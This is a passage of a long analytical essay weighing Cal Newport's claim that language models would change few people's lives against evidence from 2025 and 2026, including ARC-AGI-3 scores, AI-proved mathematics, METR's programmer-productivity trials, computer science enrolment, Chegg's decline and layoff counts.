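The last step in this story is weak. Companies had relied heavily on post-training for only about a year, which is not long enough to find its limits. Nobody knew whether a pre-trained model limits post-training the way an engine limits how far a car can be tuned. Training on problems with checkable answers might also make a model better at correcting its own mistakes or abandoning a bad approach, which would help with other work. Newport cited Marcus's observation that few companies found the 2025 models much more useful than the 2024 ones. That could mean the models had barely improved, or that the companies had not yet worked out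 how to use them.

Newport did hedge. He asked whether AI was about as good as it would be "for a while", and said that readers could ignore the executives "at least for now".

### The agents that did not join the workforce

The December article, "Why A.I. Didn't Transform Our Lives in 2025", was about predictions for the year that had not come true. Newport recalled in a companion post, *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, that Altman had begun the year by writing that the first agents might "join the workforce" and materially change what companies produced. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, had promised that ChatGPT would do things in the real world, such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms. Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, expected a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars.

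Agents had become good at multi-step programming, which gave some reason to hope that the same skill would carry over to other office work. By Newport's account, it did not. In one of his examples, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spent fourteen minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. Marcus told him that the companies were "building clumsy tools on top of clumsy tools" and that language models could never deliver what had been promised. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought it more accurate to call this the decade of the agent than the year of the agent.

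This was right about 2025. The best evidence is the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built from real freelance jobs. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it contains 240 projects from 23 kinds of work, representing more than 6,000 hours of professional labour worth over $140,000. United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* reports that the best agent when the benchmark launched, Manus, completed 2.5 percent of the projects to a professional standard. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 2.1 percent and GPT-5 completed 1.7 percent.

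The failed predictions led Newport to hope that people would stop reacting to what AI might do and react instead to its "real, present capabilities". This lesson differs slightly from the Impacts rule, because a model's ability to do a job has no impact if nobody gives it that job. Present capabilities also turned out to be a poor guide to those of the following autumn.

### Games without instructions

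ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based computer games that come with no instructions, so a player has to explore, guess the goal, work out the rules and then plan a route to the end. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tried the games on about 500 members of the public before the launch in March 2026, and people could solve all of them. Every frontier AI system tested at the launch scored below 1 percent, and the highest score was 0.50 percent, by Claude Opus 4.6 (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). Newer models did no better in May, when ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Opus 4.7. At that point, someone arguing that AI had reached a plateau could have cited these scores with some confidence.

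The scores then rose very quickly. The table's July figure comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, and its September figures from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Zvi Mowshowitz reported the results for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and quoted ARC Prize's figures for GPT-6.2 Astra in another post that month.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the developer's models |
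|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50 percent | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43 percent | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 percent | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 percent | 99.9 percent |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 percent | 100 percent |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 percent | 97.7 percent |

The setups differ in what a model retains between moves. The standard one keeps only the notes the model writes, while the adapted one also keeps its hidden reasoning. At low reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5 percent with the standard setup and 98.0 percent with the adapted one. An apparent lack of ability can therefore partly reflect a lack of memory, which is a reason to be careful with low scores as well as high ones.

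ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than models even after models learned to finish the games. With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average.

Developers may have trained their models for this kind of puzzle. Opus 5 was the first record-holder whose developers could have known the format in advance, and The Decoder reported a much smaller improvement on Witness, a private set of puzzle games maintained by the researcher Guanghan Ning. When one of those games combined its rules in an unfamiliar way, Opus 5 did worse than the older Opus 4.8. Still, training for the format can hardly explain all of the improvement, since the ARC-AGI-3 games used for the official scores are not public. ARC Prize called GPT-6 Astra a step change in what frontier models can do, but not artificial general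 intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life.

### Mathematics

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, one of the main open problems in theoretical computer science. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explained in *The Mathocalypse* that the result makes it NP-hard to even slightly beat the standard approximations for many optimisation problems. This means no fast method can do so unless a huge class of problems that experts believe to be hard are all easy. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof uses a completely new construction.

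The Riemann hypothesis fell six weeks later. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and it describes how the prime numbers are distributed. On the same day as the Unique Games proof, OpenAI had announced a proof of a weaker version, which Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* called an important stepping stone. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the full hypothesis. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* recounts what followed. Alpöge published no ordinary paper but 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof step by step. The next day a group of independent mathematicians announced that several checking programs had accepted all of it. (Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had been writing a 900-page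 proof without AI, and his colleagues are still reading the draft.)

Newport's August forecast allowed for gradual advances. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating had not expected to see even the weaker result in his lifetime, and he called the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

But if Newport is right about post-training, mathematics is where we should expect the most progress, because a computer can check the answers. Understanding AI raised the possibility that the kind of intelligence needed for mathematics and coding doesn't extend far beyond them, so a model could settle the Riemann hypothesis and still struggle to plan a wedding.

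### Paid remote work

Freelance work is a better test of that possibility, and of the promises about agents. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported new results for the Remote Labor Index. Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8 percent of the projects at least as well as the paid professional, compared with 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5. Fable 5's share is about 38 of the 240 projects, up from 6 for the best agent when the index launched. If we treat the projects as a random sample of such work, the 95 percent intervals are about 12 to 21 percent for Fable 5 and 1 to 5 percent for the earlier agent, so luck is very unlikely to explain the rise.

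Some of the improvement came from how the models were tested. The newer models had better software around them, and a second agent criticised each piece of work before it went to the judges. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, and the others $50. But an employer could make the same arrangements, so these gains are real for practical purposes.

The human judges compared each result with the professional's and passed 6.25 percent of GPT-5.5's projects. An automated judge that the testers had also tried passed 17.9 percent. One reason for the difference is that a judge has to open the files in professional software, which agents are bad at. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 had made a malformed 3D model and supplied an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a rendering of it. A judge could discover this only by looking at the model.

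Fable 5 still failed more than four in five projects. When asked to redraw an engagement ring with a differently cut stone, it did far better than its predecessors but drew crude, rounded prongs that a jeweller would not accept. In November, Mowshowitz singled out Fable 5.2's gain on the index as large and important.

Work inside an organisation is harder to test because it depends so much on context. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried the models on its own staff's tasks, including graphic design and planning research. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65 percent of the available marks. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two that ranked highest on Epoch's general capability index.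 None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

### Which claims failed

The suggestion that AI was about as good as it would be for a while was wrong. Newport's August forecast of gradual advances was also wrong, at least for mathematics and unfamiliar games. The other part of his forecast, that AI would transform only a few fields, is about effects and may still be right.

His technical explanation must also be wrong somewhere, but outsiders can't easily tell where. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to years of work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. Either pre-training had not reached its limit or post-training can produce large leaps, depending on which accounted for most of the improvement.

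The December article has held up better. It was right about 2025, and Karpathy's estimate of a decade still looks sensible. Marcus's "never" has not been refuted, since agents fail at most freelance projects, but their success rate rose sixfold in under a year, which is not what one would expect from a technology near its limit.

### Abilities the models may never have

A more careful sceptic can accept every result from 2026. Steven Byrnes, in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023), argued that AI would remain dangerous even if language models stopped improving before they became "transformative AI", meaning AI that radically changes the world. He thought they probably would stop before then, but the post does not argue for this. In June 2026 he added a note saying that he stood by the post but regretted the word "plateau". The chess program Stockfish shows no sign of a plateau,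 he pointed out, and each new version crushes the last, but no version will ever take over the world. Similarly, language models might get better at some things indefinitely but always be bad at others that transformative AI needs.

This is much harder to refute than a claim that progress has stopped, partly because Byrnes does not list the missing abilities. He withholds most of his reasons because he thinks publishing them could help someone build dangerous AI sooner. That may be responsible, but it leaves other people with little to test. Without a list, a defender can respond to each new success by saying the models were always going to be good at it. Byrnes did give one reason in a comment under the post. He thought dangerous capabilities required reinforcement learning to be central to a system, not just a final adjustment. That reason is weaker now because developers use reinforcement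 learning far more heavily than they did in 2023.

Thane Ruthenis made riskier predictions in *A Bear Case* (2025). He expected GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 to bring small improvements in quality and "meaningless benchmark jumps". Reinforcement learning would make the models reliable at certain fixed tasks, but the gains would not spread far beyond subjects where answers are easy to check. He thought the models could solve problems whose solutions were in the training data, along with some close variants. A model that can do one task often can't do a very similar one, though a person usually can. He also thought the models were as bad as ever at staying on course through a long task once it went beyond the patterns they had memorised.

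Ruthenis's predictions about GPT-6 assumed a model made with vastly more pre-training, so the actual GPT-6 is not an exact test of them. But his claim about long tasks looks wrong. A 17-million-line proof is a very long task to keep on track, even if a mathematician gave some of the direction, and Mowshowitz reports that a team of 1,000 agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. The Unique Games proof, as Moshkovitz describes it, is also hard to explain by memorised solutions. Ruthenis had doubted that longer reasoning would lead to "math being solved", and admitted that if it did, the rest of his predictions might be invalid. Mathematics still has open problems, but that condition now largely holds.

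The idea of scattered competence has more support. Fable 5.2 set a record on ARC-AGI-3, yet it scored only 7.2 percent on a benchmark of legal work, up from 6.4, and its scores on two medical benchmarks fell slightly. In a simulated vending machine business, it paid 40 percent more for stock than it needed to. But Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, collected more than 60,000 ratings from experienced workers on over 6,000 tasks and found that models had mostly improved broadly and steadily, not in sudden jumps on a few tasks. The researchers chose text-based tasks that a language model could plausibly do, so their study can't reveal an ability that models lack altogether.

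Readers of *A Bear Case* argued about what would change its author's mind. One complained that the tests Ruthenis proposed were so demanding that a model passing them would practically be a general intelligence. Another replied that easier tests had a bad record, because earlier thinkers had believed that chess or conversation required general intelligence, and machines managed both without it. Both have a point, since strict tests avoid false alarms but give the people who rely on them almost no warning.

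### Would a new paradigm count?

If language models do lack something essential, it is tempting to conclude that general intelligence must be far away. Scott Alexander disputes this in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He uses Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something which has lasted a number of years will probably last about as long again. In its usual mathematical form, the chance that a paradigm which is a years old survives for another t years is

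a / (a + t)

The transformer, the design behind today's language models, dates from 2017, nine years before Alexander wrote. The formula gives an even chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25 percent chance within three, since the chance of no such advance in three years is 9/12, or 75 percent. Modern deep learning, the wider family of methods, was sixteen years old, which gives a 25 percent chance of a comparable advance within about five years. Alexander adds that a new method would spread quickly, because companies already own the computers to scale it up, but he doubts they will need a new method while scaling still works.

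The argument usefully counters the inference "not language models, so not soon", but its numbers depend on which landmark is chosen. Alexander's list includes chain-of-thought reasoning, from 2024. If that is the right comparison, the 25 percent point comes after eight months. He had objected to Cowen that people can usually find a base rate to suit them, and the objection applies here too.

A new paradigm would be mostly irrelevant to the AI null hypothesis, because Newport's claim covers only large language models. Byrnes and Ruthenis also set a much higher bar than Newport did, general intelligence rather than notable impact. Smartphones changed most people's lives without being a general intelligence. Ruthenis expected language models to be "heavily integrated into the economy" as tools by the 2030s, which some people would call a notable impact. He may be right about general intelligence,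 and Newport's null hypothesis may still be false.

### From capability to effect

One of Newport's reasons for the null hypothesis in 2023 was that the models would run into technical limits. The results of 2026 take away much of that reason. How far this should lower the probability of the null depends on how closely effects follow capabilities:

P(null) = P(null | plateau) × P(plateau) + P(null | no plateau) × P(no plateau)

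Suppose someone in 2023 thought a plateau as likely as not, and gave the null hypothesis a 45 percent chance if there was a plateau and a 15 percent chance if there wasn't. Their overall probability for the null is 30 percent, and it falls to 15 once they are sure there is no plateau. Someone else might think that habits, regulations and the pace of reorganisation matter far more than the quality of the models, and choose 32 and 28 percent. Their probability also starts at 30 but falls only to 28. The figures are invented, but two people who agree about every benchmark can differ in how much ruling out a plateau lowers their probability for the null.

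There are good reasons to distinguish AI's benchmark scores from its economic impact, which Hong and colleagues note seems to be growing more slowly. Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models for the tests. Even the benchmarks of paid work use tidy assignments. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) warned that high scores on the Remote Labor Index and two similar tests would not mean that AI could do a whole digital job. Executives' forecasts about employment have also been less accurate than their forecasts about the models. According to Newport, Altman said in 2026 that he was "delighted" to have been wrong about a "jobs apocalypse".

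A model can affect most people's lives only if people and firms use it for something that matters to them, at a price they will pay and with errors they can tolerate. The Riemann hypothesis is now a theorem, and that by itself has changed the daily lives of very few people outside mathematics.

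## Software development: autocomplete or upheaval?

Language models have had a better chance to make a difference in programming than in almost any other occupation. A computer can check much of the work, AI companies train their models heavily on it, and programmers are used to changing their tools. If the models have helped programmers only a little, the AI null hypothesis looks strong.

In 2023, Newport suggested that language models might help programmers no more than autocomplete had. He put autocomplete in the same class as version control, which is software that records every change to a program so that several people can work on it and undo mistakes. But he gave no figure for the time either tool saved, so he could have meant that language models might save programmers about as much time as those tools did, or that they might only make the same job a bit easier.

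### The trial of early 2025

The best-known test of how much time AI saves came from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to improve. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the programmers had contributed to theirs for an average of five years.

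Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. They recorded their screens, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

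Because the programmers defined the tasks before the coin toss, they couldn't look more productive by writing longer code or splitting one job into several. Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or contributions, both of which AI can inflate. Laboratory studies had used artificial tasks. Peng and colleagues, for example, found a 56 percent speedup when programmers wrote a very basic web server, a kind of program that appears many times in a model's training text.

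METR measured the effect of AI as

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

Across 246 tasks, AI made the programmers take 19 percent longer. They had forecast that it would cut their time by 24 percent, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Experts were further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39 percent and machine-learning researchers 38 percent. The programmers were otherwise decent judges of their own work, since their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at about 0.6.

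The screen recordings help explain the slowdown. With AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting the model, waiting for it, checking its output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions. The slowdown was worse on tasks they knew well. They also complained that the model lacked unwritten knowledge about their projects. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found support for five, though they had too little data to be sure of any one.

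This was a small trial of experts working on code they knew very well, and its confidence interval ran from 2 to 39 percent slower. As Becker and colleagues acknowledged, it could not show how AI affects beginners, new projects or work on unfamiliar programs. In the summer of 2025, Newport contrasted the trial with articles predicting that programmers would become obsolete. The trial was a good reason to be less confident in those predictions, but it measured how long tasks took and did not measure employment.

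The trial's most durable finding is probably the 39-point gap between measured and perceived speed. The gap matters because much of the later evidence about AI and programming consists of programmers' own reports of how much faster they have become.

### Programmers who would not work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. The programmers worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. METR (2026) published the results in February.

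| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 programmers | 19 percent longer | 2 to 39 percent longer |
| Late 2025, 10 of the same programmers | 18 percent shorter | 38 percent shorter to 9 percent longer |
| Late 2025, 47 new programmers | 4 percent shorter | 15 percent shorter to 9 percent longer |

Both intervals from late 2025 include zero, but neither is narrow enough to show that AI makes little difference. The second row is also compatible with AI saving more than a third of a programmer's time. The returning programmers seem to have gone from being slower with AI to being faster with it, although a sample of ten is too small to establish by how much.

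METR doubts its own estimates, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30 and 50 percent of those who did take part said they had kept certain tasks out of the trial. One avoided submitting any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. One programmer completed none of the tasks for which the coin toss ruled out AI.

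Suppose that one task in five is missing from the data for this reason, and that AI would halve the time it takes. If AI saves 4 percent on the other tasks, the true average saving is

0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 50 = 13.2 percent

which is more than three times what the trial would report. (These shares are invented.) METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates, but it calls the data "only very weak evidence" of how much larger. It had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which may have driven some people away. And programmers who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited.

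A blogger's reanalysis of the data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), estimated a speedup of 6 percent overall and 12 percent on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. AI did help more on the tasks where programmers expected it to, but even there it helped modestly. This is a reason not to assume large speedups on the tasks nobody submitted, though those tasks may be different.

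The refusals are weaker evidence of an upheaval than they seem. Most programmers would presumably also turn down $50 an hour to work without version control, and Newport counts version control as an ordinary improvement.

METR is now considering shorter and better-paid experiments, or giving everyone the same fixed task again. It could also assign each person to use AI for everything or for nothing. That would stop programmers from choosing which tasks to submit, but it would deter even more of the enthusiasts and require more participants to detect the same effect.

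METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. The two answers differ partly because AI changes what people choose to do. For example, a researcher might spend an afternoon building an interactive dashboard that would once have taken weeks, even if they don't need it.

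Even the lower figures are doubtful. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain. It could inspect the finished work of two, and both had overstated their gains. Respondents also believed that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when it was slowing down the participants in METR's first trial.

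### From code to finished software

AI writes a great deal of code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its own software, up from a few percent in early 2025. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI writes 75 percent of the company's new code and that engineers then approve it. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), which collects such statements, agents at the payments company Stripe complete more than 1,300 changes a week that contain no human-written code. Leading companies are ahead of most others. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) cites an estimate that 29 percent of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub had adopted coding agents by February 2026, but METR put Claude Code's share of all changes there at about 4 percent that month.

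The share of code written by AI, however large, doesn't measure how much more work gets done. If programmers write as much code as before and a model adds four times as much worthless code, the model's share is 80 percent even though nobody has gained anything.

Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it says this "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to work out what the figure implies for research. In the simplest version of his model, coding and all other work matter equally:

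output = √(code × other work)

Eight times the code then gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. But this assumes a line of code is worth as much as before. In METR's first trial, programmers wrote 47 percent more lines per hour of expected work when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is padded to the same degree, the gain falls to 2.3. If half of the remaining code is barely useful, it falls to about 1.6. Kwa thinks the true figure is above 2, but some of his colleagues disagree.

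METR later spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November. Employees who used the company's best unreleased model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. But the company's models were improving only 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8), as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reported. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and considered the employees' estimates very weak evidence.

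Even the 1.9 figure is uncertain. The index behind it covers tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* that AI was speeding up the company's research, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. Still, a year's work in about six months is a far larger speedup than autocomplete ever gave anyone. The figure comes from a company that builds the tools, pays far less than the retail price for them and employs some of the people best able to use them.

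Ordinary companies seem to get less. Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, followed 22,000 programmers until May 2026. Individual programmers produced more, but the time spent reviewing code, the bugs per programmer and the incidents per change grew several times faster than their output. Programmers who write more code will produce more bugs, but that doesn't explain the rise in incidents per change.

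The gains also shrink by the time they reach users. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) describes a study in which AI tools increased the number of code changes programmers saved more than they increased the number of projects or releases. The study also found more new applications in software marketplaces but no matching rise in total use. This gives some reason to doubt that making code easier to produce will change daily life, although total use could stay flat even as software improves, because people have limited time for it and a better application may replace a worse one. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) found that agents sped up work meaningfully only in projects that had not used AI before, but made code more complex regardless of prior use.

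A team can use AI to produce far more code and still finish only slightly sooner. Suppose a project takes 100 hours: 40 to write the code, 20 to review it, and 40 to decide what to build, test it and deal with customers. AI cuts the writing to 5 hours, but there is more code to check, so the review takes 40. The project now takes 85 hours, so the customer gets the product 15 percent sooner, even though the programmers feel that their work has changed completely.

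Much of this evidence concerns the tools of 2025. The programmer Simon Willison dates an "inflection point" in coding agents to November of that year. He also says in *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny’s Podcast* (Willison, 2026) that the bottleneck has moved to testing, which fits the example.

### Checking the code

AI may help with the checking too. Anthropic says an automatic review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. A more ambitious method is formal verification, which proves that a stated kind of mistake can't happen on any input the proof covers, whereas a test checks only some inputs. A computer can check the proof. Writing such proofs has been so laborious that hardly anybody does it. The proof for seL4, a kernel (the core of an operating system), took 20 person-years.

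Language models may make such proofs affordable for ordinary software. They can already write very long mathematical proofs.

But a proof covers only what somebody thought to specify. *The Customer Is the Builder* mentions a physicist who noticed an invalid physical calculation in an agent's code, which had passed every numerical test. A proof could also have missed the error if nobody had written the correct physics into the specification.

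Autocomplete sped up what programmers were already doing, whereas Anthropic says Claude also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years.

### Students turn away

Students seem to expect an upheaval. Undergraduate computer science enrolment at four-year US colleges dropped 12.4 percent in the fall of 2026, according to National Student Clearinghouse data in Higher Ed Dive's *Undergraduate enrollment inched up this fall, while master’s dips 3.7%* (2026). The figures are preliminary and come from 46 percent of the institutions that report to the Clearinghouse. *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (Rembert, 2026) reports that undergraduate programmes have lost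 18.4 percent of their students over two years, and graduate programmes 27.1 percent. Engineering enrolment grew by more than 6 percent.

AI is not the only possible cause. The number of international graduate students fell by about 10,000 in the fall of 2025, when the government was restricting visas, and that must account for some of the loss in graduate programmes. Visa restrictions can't easily explain the undergraduate decline. KIOS's *More students are going to college. Affordability and workforce training are factors* (2026) reported that the number of international undergraduates rose that fall. It rose again in the spring, when computer science enrolment still fell by 8.4 percent at four-year institutions, according to the National Student Clearinghouse's *Spring Enrollment* (2026). Layoffs at technology companies are a better alternative explanation. Unemployment among recent computer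 science graduates had already reached 7 percent in 2024, before coding agents worked well, and enrolment also fell steeply after the dot-com crash of 2000.

Students do mention AI, though. In a May 2026 poll by CNBC and SurveyMonkey (2026), four in ten said they had considered changing their field of study because of it. These students are doing what Newport advised against, since many are reacting to a forecast. But a change of degree is a real change in someone's life, whether or not the forecast comes true. (Whether AI has actually reduced the employment of young programmers is a separate question.)

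### Newport's small businesses

In a May podcast episode, *Has AI Conquered Coding?*, Newport (2026) still doubted that AI had conquered coding, and warned that programmers who rely on it lose their skills. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) offers some support for the warning, as its full title includes the claim that coding agents "improve productivity but harm understanding".

In June he wrote about people who had never been programmers. As a teenager he had a summer job at a management consulting firm, where he built rough web applications to manage timesheets and track the IT department's inventory. For The New Yorker, he interviewed several small business owners who used AI heavily, and found that they were making the same sort of thing by "vibe coding", which means describing a program in ordinary language and letting a model write it.

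*Instead of Taking Your Job, A.I. Might Transform It* places this in the history of the personal computer. Early machines came with the programming language BASIC so that owners could write whatever programs they needed, but most people found it too hard, and one small mistake could crash a program. In 1979 a company released VisiCalc, the first electronic spreadsheet, for $100. It sold more than 700,000 copies in under six years, and people got used to buying professional software instead of writing their own. Language models have made it practical again for computer owners to create the programs they need.

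In a blog post about this article, Newport conceded that AI was "undeniably" affecting knowledge work. He found it reassuring that the owners' tools made no one superfluous, much as his own had put no consultants out of work. We can't infer from a handful of enthusiastic owners how common this is or what will happen to employment. But his reporting undermines his 2023 comparison to autocomplete, because autocomplete is useful only to someone who is already writing code, and these owners got working software by asking for it.

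### One occupation and most people

The autocomplete comparison has failed as a description of what programmers do. One Anthropic employee has gone five months without writing a line of code by using Claude, which autocomplete never let anyone do. The comparison may still hold as an estimate of the time saved outside the AI companies. METR's trials are compatible with a modest gain, though later trials will have to measure much better tools. Software development also still exists as a field, which was another of Newport's questions.

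Even if AI had transformed the work of every programmer, most people's lives would be unchanged unless the effects spread, because software developers make up between 1 and 2 percent of American workers. The effects could spread through attacks on software, or through better or cheaper software, though there is little sign of the latter in the marketplace data so far. They could also spread if other occupations changed in the same way. Willison calls software engineers "bellwethers for other information workers", but a lawyer can't run tests on a contract to see whether it works, and agents still fail at most freelance projects.

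Delegating work to AI has begun to spread beyond programming. A 2026 survey by Epoch AI found that one in five workers delegate work to AI, and that they use two-thirds of the results with at most minor changes. That is many more people than program for a living, but still well short of most workers.

The transformation of programming is weaker evidence against the null hypothesis if programming suits language models unusually well. If, for that reason, the chance of seeing this much change was 60 percent under the null, and 90 percent otherwise, someone who started at 30 percent for the null would drop to about 22 percent. Someone who thinks programming differs little from other office work would put the 60 percent figure much lower, and should by now have largely given up on the null.

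## Chegg, layoffs blamed on AI, and AI revenue

Newport told his listeners to watch for companies that close or dismiss 30 percent of their staff. Such events are evidence against the AI null hypothesis only if AI caused them and they harm a great many people. There have been plenty of both since 2023, but hundreds of thousands of American firms close in an ordinary year, and companies were cutting staff long before language models existed.

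### What happened to Chegg

Chegg sold students, most of them American, a monthly subscription to worked solutions for homework problems. On 1 May 2023 its chief executive, Dan Rosensweig, told investors that ChatGPT was slowing Chegg's growth in new customers, and the next day the shares lost almost half their value. Discussing the news on his podcast, Newport could see how a chatbot might undercut anyone who sells ready-made solutions, but he also suspected that teachers would easily recognise a model's writing.

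If they did, Chegg still lost subscribers. It had 4.8 million in the autumn of 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, 4.4 million a year later, 3.8 million in the autumn of 2024 and 2.6 million by the summer of 2025. Chegg reported revenue of $78 million for the third quarter of 2025, 42 percent less than a year before. It dismissed 22 percent of its staff in May 2025 and another 45 percent in October, so the October cut alone exceeded Newport's threshold.

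Chegg's shares had traded above $110 in February 2021. By November 2025 the company was worth about $96 million, according to StockStory's *CHGG Q3 Deep Dive* (2025), and a year later finanzen.at's *Chegg* (2026) listed the share at 0.44, presumably in euros. Chegg is still operating. It has repaid its debts and is giving up homework help for career training and a job site for students.

The end of the pandemic, rather than AI, explains much of the fall in Chegg's share price. Chegg boomed while students were stuck at home, and in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT, its shares lost almost half their value in one day after it reported weak demand. Just before Rosensweig's warning, they were about 85 percent below their peak. But Chegg still had 9 percent more subscribers in the autumn of 2022 than a year earlier, so the end of the pandemic can't easily explain why it has lost so many since.

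Google is a more serious rival explanation. In May 2024 it began showing American users AI-written answers above its search results, and Chegg had relied on students who found its pages through search. Chegg sued Google in February 2025, and said later that year that it had lost subscribers and advertising because of the drop in traffic. The timing fits, because the number of subscribers fell by 8 percent in the year to autumn 2023 but by about 40 percent in the year to summer 2025. However, chatbots also got much better over those two years, and more students got used to them, so we can't tell from the timing how much of the loss Google caused.

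That question matters for the lawsuit but hardly matters for the null hypothesis, because Google also uses a language model to write its answers. Language models probably did ruin Chegg's homework business, which makes it a very clear example of Newport's sign.

Chegg's decline is still weak evidence of how AI has affected most people. The 2.2 million subscribers it lost in under three years equal less than 1 percent of the US population, and many of them presumably still get homework answers elsewhere. The lives of Chegg's employees changed most, and they numbered about two thousand before the large cuts began. Tracking failing companies also reveals only the losses. If a student now gets free help that used to require a subscription, the student benefits, but no company reports that benefit to investors.

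### The running count of layoffs

Chegg lost customers to AI. Companies that blame AI for layoffs more often mean that they need fewer people to do the same work. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, records the reasons American employers give when they announce job cuts. The totals below come from Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, and from BenefitsPRO's *US job cuts soar 54% to highest level since 2020* (2025). IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026) gives the 2026 cuts that employers attributed to AI.

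| Period | Cuts attributed to AI | All announced cuts | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to November 2025 | 54,694 | 1,170,821 | 5 percent |
| January to November 2026 | 142,393 | 692,510 | 21 percent |
| May 2026 | 38,579 | 97,006 | 40 percent |
| October 2026 | 1,265 | 43,994 | 3 percent |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28 percent |

AI's share of announced job cuts for the year has quadrupled, but partly because employers announced far fewer cuts for other reasons. If those had stayed at their 2025 level, AI's share in 2026 would be 11 percent. About half the drop came from the government, which had announced almost 300,000 cuts in the first eleven months of 2025.

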